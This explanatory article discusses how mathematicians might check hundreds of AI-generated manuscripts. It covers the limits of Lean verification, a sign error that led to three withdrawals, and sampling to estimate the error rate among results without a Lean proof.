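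For a mathematical proof, Lean is close to an ideal trusted answer. Like an employer's report of wages, it lets a computer check every case with little effort. Checking a proof can also take less time than finding it. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that, according to OpenAI, its model worked for 88 hours on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about how fluids move, and that formalising and verifying the solution took another 17. But Lean confirms only that a proof establishes the statement written in Lean. A mathematician still has to judge whether that statement expresses the original question and whether the assumptions are reasonable.

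The first corrections came within a day. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error, which invalidated an argument in one of them and affected two related papers. It also revised 14 others to correct proofs, statements, assumptions and citations. Fakti reports that the company found these problems in its own audit. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most results to be correct or repairable, but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is most concerned about the results without a Lean proof.

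Some of the papers are also hard to check because they are hard to understand. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems and found it unintelligible. The writer also asked ChatGPT about one of the most prominent results and got the answer that it was a serious hallucination. Without an expert's verdict, nobody can tell whether the paper or ChatGPT is wrong.

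Most of the 722 manuscripts had yet to receive an independent review, so more than the three withdrawn may have had fatal errors. Mathematicians could estimate the error rate among the results without a Lean proof by reviewing a random sample of them. If three out of 30 were wrong, the rate would probably lie between 2% and 27%. They still wouldn't know which of the unreviewed papers were wrong, so anyone building on a particular result would have to check it first. Reviewers might start with the papers that others depend on, since a single sign error invalidated three papers.
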